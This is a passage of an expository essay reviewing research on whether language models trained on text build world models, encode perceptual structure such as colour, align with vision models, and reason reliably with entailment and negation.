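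A probe could produce a decent world map even if the model represented only which country each place was in. The probe could learn the countries' locations from its training data and put every place in the middle of its country. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe, then tested it on that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, which would be 0.5 by chance. Leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as only weak evidence that the model represents the map, because it might represent a hierarchy of regions instead.

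They also found a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model whose activation tracked release dates. They gave the model unfinished sentences about a famous song, film and book, each ending in "was written in 19", and set the neuron to different values. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases, so the model uses this date information, at least in such sentences. A comparable test for the map would be to move a city on it and see whether the model's answers about distances change.

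The map is less surprising given that earlier studies had recovered the rough relative positions of cities from how often their names occur together in text, much as the distributional hypothesis would predict. Knowing a fixed fact, such as that Lisbon is west of Madrid, also differs from tracking Priya's keys, whose location changes during the story.

### An impossible map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested coherence with taxi directions in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets, and trained models on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and the turns between them. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks that eventually reached the destination.

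Both models seemed to have learned the city's layout. Nearly all the turns they predicted were possible, and a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

But predicting one legal step at a time can require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two boards may differ in every column and still allow the same next moves, so testing whether a model distinguishes them requires checking longer sequences of moves.

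They therefore compared longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same remaining directions. On this test, the model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1, and the model trained on random wandering scored 0.50. Routes that reach different intersections should allow some different directions. The random-wandering model scored almost perfectly on this second test, while the shortest-route model again did badly.

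When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the wandering model's directions, they had to add streets that had impossible orientations or passed over other streets. Random errors alone don't explain this, because when they added errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The incoherence mattered most on unfamiliar routes. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, the model trained on shortest routes completed 69% of its trips, down from 99%. When they replaced 10%, it completed 8%. The wandering model completed nearly every trip even when they replaced half its turns, probably because its training included many indirect routes. So a model can fail a strict test of coherence and still work despite a lot of disruption.

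Vafa and colleagues found similar problems in large language models of the time, using puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored only 0.21 on the test of whether it treated equivalent situations alike.

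### A board or a collection of local rules

The edits to the Othello model show that it uses the board, but not how it works out the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues that describes the computations of such a model as "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be that if a player moves at A4 while B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds one of the player's own, the disc at B4 flips. A model with enough of these heuristics could get nearly every square right without learning the general rule that covers them all.

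This reading fits the editing experiments. If local rules produce a representation of each square, and other rules use those representations to choose a move, then changing a square will change the move. But the rules may conflict or leave gaps in unusual positions. Nanda and colleagues had already found that from about the middle of the game, their model often settled on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be decoded. Late in a game, a move on almost any empty square is likely to be legal, so predicting empty squares may be a good enough shortcut. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the model combines the shortcut with that representation.

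Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned Othello relies on the board when it learns something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a small number of labelled games. A model that relied on the board should then give the same label to any two games that end in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer, the usual kind of network for language models, scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for one that had never learned Othello. Training on Othello helped four other kinds of network on this test, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart.

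The researchers also trained a model to write out the whole board. It often made mistakes, but the board it wrote frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They concluded that such models often recover "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. Getting a whole board right is a demanding test, because even a probe that classifies 99.6% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 77% of the time if its errors were independent.

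The earlier tests by Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave a more favourable result. A model trained on random Othello games did well both at treating identical boards alike and at telling different ones apart, while a model trained on championship games did badly. The two findings can both be right, because the earlier tests examine move prediction, which the model was trained to do, and the later one examines how it learns a new task. A model may represent the board well enough to play and still rely on something else, such as the order of the moves, when it learns to assign labels.

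Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation for why probes read some squares of the Othello board more accurately than others. In their model, linear probes were more accurate on squares that affect which moves are legal next, and the gap grew in deeper layers. They traced how training had produced each representation and found that predicting the next move contributed nothing measurable to the representations of squares irrelevant to that move. The model still learned to represent those squares because they help with later moves, and because it uses the same parameters throughout the game, so what it learns at one move carries over to others.

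### Planets and the law of gravity

In another test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of simulated planets' positions, and it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. Its predictions did not follow Newton's law, which makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. When the researchers searched for a formula that described the model's predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on a mass but not on distance.

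In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the failure to how the data was presented to the model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate word. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. It never fully learned their order, so it lacked accurate distances and could hardly work out the force.

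Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make the predictions more stable. A model that could use the last 100 positions learned the shape of each orbit. Linear probes on this model recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but did less well on the force. When a model could use only the last two positions, probes recovered the force almost perfectly and did less well on the ellipse.

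There is a simple reason why two positions favour the force. For short time steps,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration,

and gravity determines the acceleration. A model with only two positions has to compute something close to the force, while one with a longer record can fit an ellipse and continue it. The second method gave better predictions. So the model that failed to learn Newton's law hadn't necessarily failed to learn anything about orbits. It had learned the regularity that was most useful for prediction, which was the one Johannes Kepler described decades before Newton explained it. These probes show only that the quantities are decodable, and Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation than the original one.

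### Structure that a model picks up from its prompt

In all these experiments, models learned about a world during training. To follow a new story, a model has to build a representation of an unfamiliar situation from the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this with four models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families. They arranged unrelated words such as "city" and "wing" on a line or square grid that the models weren't shown, then gave the models a long sequence in which each word was next to the previous one in that layout. As in earlier work by other researchers, the models' activations gradually came to reflect the layout, with the representations of neighbouring words becoming more alike.

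The models could usually continue the sequence with a neighbouring word immediately after it. They often failed when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to answer in their own reply, after a few formatting tokens. The layout was equally clear in the activations in both cases, so a worse representation didn't cause the failure.

In a harder test, the models had to work out a rule from examples, such as "give the word two steps below this one", and apply it to a new word. On the smaller, 16-word grid, they got about 40% right at best. When the researchers gave them each word's coordinates, so they didn't have to infer the layout, some got more than 75% right. Much of the difficulty was therefore in using an inferred layout rather than in understanding the rule. The layout was also less clear in the activations for the examples than in those for the original sequence. Lepori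 and colleagues conclude that such representations are largely inert.

They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which can write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when given the coordinates, and could often tell that the hidden layout was a grid. All four models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The task is also stranger than following a story about keys, because the usual meanings of "city" and "wing" don't help a model work out where the words are.

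## How much perceptual meaning text carries

A model could track a red scarf perfectly through a long story without having any information about what red looks like. But the people who wrote its training text could see, and what they saw affected what they wrote. They describe flames and autumn leaves as orange or yellow, but hardly ever as blue. A model trained only on text might therefore infer something about how things look, sound and feel. Colour is the easiest case to check, because psychologists have measured how similar different colours look to people.

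### Colour words and perceived colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used a dataset in which 51 Americans had named each of 330 colour samples. They placed the 18 most common names in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space where the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. They ran sentences like "the skirt is red" through BERT and two similar text-only models, and averaged the activations for each colour word into a vector.

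The main test ranks all pairs of colours by similarity, once using the model's vectors and once using the colour space, and compares the two rankings. BERT scored 0.24, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. On questions such as whether red is more like orange than green is like pink, the two rankings agree roughly 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relation is weak but real, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours' positions. It came mostly from broad groups, with violet near purple and pink and far from olive and black. The order within these groups didn't match consistently. A much simpler method that gives each word a single fixed vector scored 0.23.

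In a second test, Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map from the models' vectors to the colour space. The map explained about three quarters of the variation in the samples' positions after they subtracted the score of a control with shuffled colours. This result is less impressive than it looks, because each sample's vector was a weighted average of the vectors for the names people had given it, so the map had to learn only where 18 names belong. It could probably have learned this from 18 random vectors too, which would explain why plain counts of neighbouring words did almost as well.

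Colour words matched the colour space less well when they often appeared in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", and better when they described many different kinds of thing. Direct statements like "The banana is yellow" made no measurable difference to the match.

Later models can give ratings directly. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how similar two colours, notes or tastes are, with each one described in text. The best correlations with human ratings were 0.92 for pitch and 0.89 for both loudness and colour, but only 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sounds of musical instruments. People's own ratings of consonants weren't very consistent. GPT-3 rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. Someone who has read about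 octaves could do that without having heard a note, so these scores show that text contains a lot of information about perception, but not that a model could recognize an octave in a recording.

### Learning directions and colours from a few examples

The octopus that came ashore could name colours it had never been shown because it already knew how the words were related. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried something similar with GPT-3 and four sizes of GPT-2. They represented directions as grids of zeros with a single 1, so that a 1 in the top row might mean "north". The prompt included labelled grids for some directions, such as north and east, and the model had to name a direction missing from those examples, such as south. For colours, the prompt paired 63 RGB codes with their names. Many of these colours were similar, such as shades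 of red, and the model had to name colours from another region, such as blue.

Web pages contain many tables of colour codes, so GPT-3 might have memorized the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the worlds. If the prompt labels east as "north", a model that has learned how the directions are related should label west as "south". They also scrambled the labels, which destroys these relations.

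| GPT-3's first answer | True labels | Rotated labels | Scrambled labels | Guessing within the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so memorized tables can't explain its success. But it was wrong most of the time. A model that only avoided the directions in the prompt would also beat the guessing rate, though probably not by enough to reach 30%. The GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on directions. The scoring for colours was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", but GPT-3's wrong answers tended to be close to the right colour.

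### Ratings of sight, touch and movement

Colours and directions have unusually neat structures. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered far more of the vocabulary. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in existing surveys. The ratings included, for instance, how pleasant "flower" is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the hand. For each model and feature, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people at least as well as those people agreed with one another.

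| Kind of feature | Examples | Cases where the model agreed as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | pleasantness, excitement, size | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | sight, smell, touch | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | hand, foot, mouth | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 achieved all six of the successes on sensory and motor features. The human standard isn't very demanding, because people often disagree, and a model that gives typical answers can agree with each person better than people agree with one another. All four models beat it for pleasantness in this way. Failing to meet it on sensory and motor features is therefore a clear shortfall.

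GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text and feedback. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest for features closely related to sight, such as how easily people can picture a thing. How closely a feature relates to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM.

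This doesn't show that images caused the improvement, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 had improved about as much on pitch and taste as on colour. Xu and colleagues themselves report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model with feedback training, performed about as well as GPT-4. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's ratings than were those of GPT-4o, a later model built to handle images and sound.

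Poor ratings may also reflect trouble with the task. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. Its ratings of how visual things are barely correlated with people's (−0.08). Further training on human ratings of English words raised the match between how the model and people arranged 1,572 test words by their sensory and motor ratings from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58.

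Ratings of "shout" and "whisper" contain no direct information about how much people experience "velvet" by touch, so the model probably already had much of that information but hadn't been using it to give ratings. It might also have learned some rough rules, such as giving words for solid objects high scores for sight. Training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less, so the new skill depended heavily on the training format.

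These studies all used models from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest current ones also learn from images.

### Why text contains so many black sheep

A model might represent exactly how black and white are related and still not capture what colour sheep usually are. Suppose a writer sees 95 white sheep and 5 black ones. Because readers assume sheep are white, the writer mentions the colour of only 1% of the white sheep but half of the black ones. That makes an average of 0.95 mentions of white sheep and 2.5 of black sheep. Someone who judged only by counting these mentions would conclude that most sheep are black.

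Reporting bias is the tendency to mention what is unusual and leave out what is normal. The theorem about entailment relies on the same tendency. In 2020, Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi tested its effect on language models by hiding colour words in Wikipedia sentences and having the models fill them in. According to Abdou and colleagues, the models had learned the usual colours of things to some extent but tended to overgeneralize.

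More text of the same kind doesn't remove the bias, because the proportion of sheep described as black stays the same. A model can correct for it if other text reveals what writers take for granted. For example, people call the odd one out in a family "the black sheep", which makes sense only if most sheep aren't black. Other writers compare small white clouds to sheep.

This kind of indirect evidence may be scarcer for movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on motor features partly because people rarely describe them. A recipe might say to knead the dough for ten minutes, but it usually won't say how your shoulders move.

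### What people born blind know about colour

Two studies that Abdou and colleagues cite suggest that people born blind can acquire a coherent understanding of colour, which John Locke and other empiricist philosophers thought impossible. Armin Saysani and colleagues found in 2018 that people born blind have a good understanding of which colours are similar. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about the colours of objects. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way as the sighted participants. For instance, both groups judged that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars are.

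Reporting bias could help explain this pattern. Sighted people have little reason to say that bananas are yellow, but they often discuss why things have the colours they do, for example when they judge whether fruit is ripe or choose a colour for a car. If so, language is better at conveying how colour works than the colours of particular things.

Unlike text-only models, however, blind people learn from more than language. Xu and colleagues point out that they can draw on touch and internal sensations, which are related to visual knowledge. Someone who has burned a finger on a stove knows something about what "red-hot" means. Blind people can also ask questions, and they learn from far less language than a model needs. The studies show that people can understand a lot about colour without seeing it, but not that text alone would have been enough.

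### Matching words by their distances

GPT-3 was given some labelled examples, but a computer can sometimes connect two sets of vectors without any. Suppose one model has learned vectors for four English words and another has learned vectors for four Hungarian words. The computer doesn't know which words correspond. It has only the distances between the vectors within each language.

| English pair | Distance | Hungarian pair | Distance |
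|---|---|---|---|
| cup, mug | 0.20 | bögre, csésze | 0.23 |
| cup, spoon | 0.50 | csésze, kanál | 0.52 |
| mug, spoon | 0.60 | bögre, kanál | 0.58 |
| cup, cloud | 0.90 | csésze, felhő | 0.88 |
| mug, cloud | 1.00 | bögre, felhő | 0.97 |
| spoon, cloud | 0.80 | felhő, kanál | 0.79 |

(The rows are already in the right order here, but the computer doesn't know that.)

"Bögre" and "csésze" are much closer together than any other Hungarian pair, so they must be "cup" and "mug" in some order. "Felhő" is far from everything, like "cloud", which leaves "spoon" for "kanál". "Csésze" must be "cup" and "bögre" "mug", because "csésze" is slightly closer than "bögre" to both of the other words, just as "cup" is slightly closer than "mug" to "spoon" and "cloud".

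A computer can do this by trying all 24 ways of matching the words and adding up the differences between the distances for each one. The right matching gives a total of 0.13, compared with 0.39 when "cup" and "mug" are swapped and 1.59 when "spoon" and "cloud" are swapped. A little noise in the distances could therefore easily mix up a cup and a mug, but it would take much more to mix up tableware and weather. Larger vocabularies have too many matchings to try one by one, so researchers use methods that improve a matching gradually.

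Alexis Conneau and colleagues did this for real languages in 2018, using vectors learned from each language's Wikipedia. The top-ranked translation was correct for about 82% of test words from English to Spanish, but only 44% from English to Russian and about a third from English to Chinese. The same year, Søgaard and two colleagues showed that the method did much worse when the two languages' texts covered different subjects.

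Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, matched models instead of languages. Each model turns a passage of text into a single vector. In each pair, they gave each model a million passages that the other was not given. They then trained a program to convert the first model's vectors into ones that resembled the second model's real vectors, while preserving the relations between passages. Converting a vector back also had to roughly recover the original. On new passages, the converted vector was closer to the correct vector than to any of 8,191 others in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

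The method needed a lot of data. In a test that varied the amount of text for one model, it worked 81% of the time with 50,000 passages but 1% with 10,000. It was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best attempt. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, success ranged from 1% to 60% for models built on different base networks. With CLIP, which had learned from images and captions, the rate ranged from nearly zero to 72%. The method matched only CLIP's vectors for text, so the experiment doesn't show that it can match words to pictures.

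*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) gets closer to perception because it compares language models' ratings with those of people who looked at colours. Hundreds of people with typical colour vision rated the similarity of 93 colours, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same colours from their codes. An algorithm then tried to match each model's ratings to the human ratings without knowing which colour was which. It matched 91.4% of the colours correctly for GPT-4 and 11.8% for GPT-3.5, compared with 1.1% by chance. GPT-3.5 was not trained on images, but the algorithm often matched its colours to similar ones even when the match was wrong.

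The same study shows that a high correlation can be misleading. Distances in CIELAB correlated at 0.71 with people's ratings, not far below GPT-4's 0.77, but the computer matched only 4.3% of the colours when it used these distances. As with the cup and the mug, the broad arrangement can be right while the details are too inaccurate to identify individual colours.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

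In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that such matches have a common cause. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they get larger and learn from more data, whether the data is text, images or sound. If this is right, a good enough text-only model would have much the same representation as an image-only model.

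Their best-known evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, a vision model found the ten most similar images, and a language model found the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the average share of the ten image-caption pairs that both models picked. Stronger language models tended to score higher.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that the collection was too small to test the hypothesis. If it contains only a few cars, those will be both models' closest matches for a picture of a car. In a much larger collection, the vision model's closest matches can be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions that name the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 images to 15 million, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and most of the remaining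 matches they inspected were near-duplicate images. Comparisons between two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so the measure itself didn't cause the drop.

The agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, to 10,000 for a million images. Agreement at this scale is roughly agreement about what kind of thing an image shows. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that newer ones did better on reasoning and knowledge tests but no longer matched the vision model more closely.

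Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. With long captions written by Gemini for photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, agreement between text and vision models rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then stopped improving. When the researchers compared each model's ranking of all image pairs by similarity, the agreement between text and vision models was 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. The figure was 77–85% when they compared only images of the same kind of object. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the two kinds of model differ most in the fine detail.

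In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Gröger and colleagues compared the scores with those for randomly paired inputs. Most of the evidence that the overall arrangements were becoming more alike disappeared, but the agreement about close neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about a thousand images, even the close neighbours are only broadly similar.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) defends part of the original hypothesis. Among 21 language models, those with better scores on a test of general knowledge matched a vision model more closely when the captions were accurate and informative. The correlation was 0.66 for detailed captions written by people, and 0.59 after another model had cut them to a tenth of their length. It was weaker for captions from Wikipedia. With good captions, text and vision models shared more than 30% of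 their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. However, this study again used 1,024 images and ten neighbours, so the objection about small collections still applies.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) found another problem with captions: language models differ in how consistently they represent several captions of the same scene. Correcting for this changed which models matched vision best and the conclusions about larger models.

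The original hypothesis therefore looks too strong. Text and vision models arrive at similar broad categories without training on each other's data, but nobody has shown that their more detailed representations are becoming the same.

### What this changes for the octopus

These experiments are relevant to how much O could learn from the cable and how much help it would then need on land, but they can't refute Bender and Koller's claim about meaning.

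O would come ashore knowing a good deal about colour, and a few labelled examples would help it match words to colours, including words that weren't in the examples. GPT-3's accuracy suggests that O would still make many mistakes, though GPT-3 dates from 2020. O would probably know less about how it feels to tie a knot.

The toy language in which "ba" and "du" mean rain and sun is an especially hard case. Two words have only one distance between them, and it stays the same if their meanings are swapped, so distances alone can't show which word means rain. Four words were enough to single out one matching. But this method needs something to match the words to, and O has nothing like that while it listens to the cable, because it has never seen anything on the islands.

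The matching results are more relevant to Bender and Koller's test with text and unconnected photographs. Researchers have since matched images with words without any paired examples, but according to Koepke and colleagues only in restricted settings, such as standard collections with 100 kinds of object. That might be enough to work out which photographs show dogs, but the test was to say how many of the dogs are jumping. This requires the kind of detail on which text and vision models agree much less.

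## Whether the learned meaning supports reasoning

If a notice reads "No buses run on public holidays" and tomorrow is a public holiday, anyone who understands the notice can conclude that there won't be a bus tomorrow. A model may represent "bus" and "holiday" much as people do and still fail to draw this conclusion, or draw it only when the wording is familiar. In 2019 the leading models failed some very simple tests of this kind. By late 2026 models were proving famous conjectures, although some recent ones still made mistakes with the word "not".

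### Word overlap and the word "not"

Researchers used to test entailment by training a model further on labelled pairs of sentences. BERT did well on such tests, but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using a shortcut, treating a sentence as entailing any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut correctly predicts that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but wrongly predicts that "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "The lawyer visited the doctors".

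"Right for the Wrong Reasons" introduced HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. Half of its sentence pairs give the wrong answer to a model that uses the shortcut of assuming a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. BERT was nearly perfect on the half where the shortcut works. It got 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor."

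The labelled pairs had encouraged this shortcut. In the collection that McCoy and colleagues used for training, 2,158 pairs fitted it and only 261 contradicted it. About half of those 261 had a negation in the first sentence only, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut, that "not" signals a contradiction. BERT probably had the information it needed to do better. Other research had shown that it could match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, and adding pairs like those in HANS to the training data reduced the errors. The result is therefore better evidence of what BERT learned from the labelled pairs than of what it had learned by predicting text. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, trained the standard way, still gets only about 10% right on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading.

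In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found a shortcut that involves negation. Their task gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two assumptions connects them. For instance, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best score was 77%, close to the 80% that people averaged without training.

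But when only one of the two assumptions contained "not", choosing that one was right 61% of the time. BERT reached 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, without the argument. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every example with the claim negated, which made the other assumption the right one. Every cue word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, and BERT's average fell to 50%, which is chance. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for the 1,210 examples it had trained on, though it might have learned something better than a shortcut from more examples.

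### What the Winograd schema scores measured

Winograd schemas, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to, were meant to be unsolvable by shortcuts. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* reports that the winning program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, hardly better than guessing, and that GPT-3 got nearly 90% in 2020. By late 2021, language models had reached about 97% on one widely used set, roughly the human score.

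GPT-3's score is the most informative of these, because GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text. But some schemas turned out to have shortcuts. In "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", a model can pick the sports car just because "sports car" and "fast" often occur together.

In 2019 researchers released WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 such sentences, after using a simple program to remove those that were too easy. Models' scores dropped, then rose as models grew, reaching nearly 90% by late 2021, compared with 94% for people. But the program had removed one sentence from many of the pairs. Another study used only complete pairs and gave credit only for getting both sentences right, which guessing achieves a quarter of the time. Models did much worse than people on this test.

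Even scoring by pairs doesn't catch a model that relies on the association between sports cars and speed, because the same association gives the right answer, the mail truck, when "faster" is changed to "slower". A better check would be "The mail truck passed the sports car because it was going faster", where the association gives the wrong answer and only the meaning of "passed" gives the right one.

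The column concludes that a machine exposed only to language can't gain the understanding of the world that language requires. The scores show only that a model could use shortcuts and still score high on these sets. They don't show how much of GPT-3's 90% came from shortcuts.

### "Let alone"

Shortcuts are less of a problem in the tests that *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* uses for rare phrases such as "let alone" and "much less". Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that huge rocks are harder to lift. A model might predict a sentence stating this simply because it is true of rocks. The researchers therefore replaced "let alone" with "or", which doesn't imply that either rock is harder to lift, and checked whether the model's preference for the true sentence weakened.

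Suppose that after the version with "or", a model rates "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" as 3 bits more likely than the same sentence with "harder". If the difference is 4 bits after the version with "let alone", the phrase has shifted the prediction in the right direction, and the example counts as correct. Guessing would score 50%.

Of the 36 models, those with fewer than about 400 million parameters generally scored at chance, with one exception. A few with about 400 million scored above 90%, and most larger ones beat chance. Even very small models did well on the grammar of the phrases, such as identifying "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" as odd.

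Pythia-12b, a model with 12 billion parameters and public copies from many stages of training, showed the order of learning most clearly. It learned the grammar early and the meaning much later, around when it was also improving on questions about physical relations. By the end of training, it could apply the meaning even when the result contradicted common sense. After "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", it gave more probability to the claim that tiny rocks are harder to lift. This is good evidence that a model can learn an inference that goes beyond familiar facts by predicting text, because the test measures the model's probabilities directly and uses no labelled examples.

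Models need a lot of text to learn what "let alone" means, however. The phrase appears about once in every 350,000 tokens of Pythia's training data, and models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears failed every test of its meaning.

Much larger models still make mistakes with related words. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested models on Japanese counterparts of words like "only" and "even". Some questions depend on what a sentence takes for granted. For example, "Even Kenji passed" takes for granted that other people passed. On these questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and several Japanese models fell by more than 50%.

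### Two recent tests of negation

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated versions such as "What is *not* the capital of Spain?", which any city but Madrid would answer correctly. When a model had answered the original question correctly, the six open models repeated that answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time.

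Yoon and colleagues found that a model often has a favourite answer to negated questions, and that it fails more often when this is also the answer it should avoid. If the favourite is "Paris", the model is especially likely to go wrong when asked what is not the capital of France. People hardly ever ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a slip. This could explain some of the repeated answers, but probably not the pattern Yoon and colleagues found, because correcting slips should not make a model fail more often when the answer to avoid is its favourite.

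They also looked at how four of the open models process "not". The word weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid", and strengthens others that favour cities in general and one or two cities in particular. Removing this change from the activations restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The model therefore only makes "Madrid" less likely, whereas people seem to use "Madrid" to work out what to exclude. If the model is very confident of "Madrid", it can still give that answer, which explains why models fail more often on questions whose original answers they are surer of.

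The results are very different when the instructions spell out what "not" means. Suppose a rota has two rules:

- Ana is on duty if Ben is not on duty.
- Ben is on duty if Ana is not on duty.

Whether Ana is on duty depends on how you read the rules. The answer is yes if she has to be on duty in at least one consistent arrangement, but no if she has to be on duty in all of them. On a third reading, the answer is undetermined. On a fourth, you try to prove that Ben is not on duty, which requires settling whether Ana is, so the search never ends.

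Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, generated 120 much longer puzzles of this type, computed the answers with logic programs, and specified which reading the models should apply. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right on all four readings. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the reading, and their answers often changed when the same rules came in a different order. OpenAI's older o4-mini was nearly perfect, but on the third reading it sometimes correctly identified a loop as undetermined and then treated it as "false".

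Claude Sonnet 5 can follow "not" through a long chain of rules, but it can also answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. It must have learned what negation does, but it probably doesn't apply this reliably when a short question strongly suggests a familiar answer.

Earlier models had trouble even noticing negation. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a 2023 study of GPT-3 and similar models found that larger ones were no better at this and sometimes worse, and that only training on instructions helped. More text prediction evidently didn't fix the problem by itself, at least at that scale.

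### Correct definitions, wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports another gap between what models can state and what they can do. In its best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explains that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme, then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

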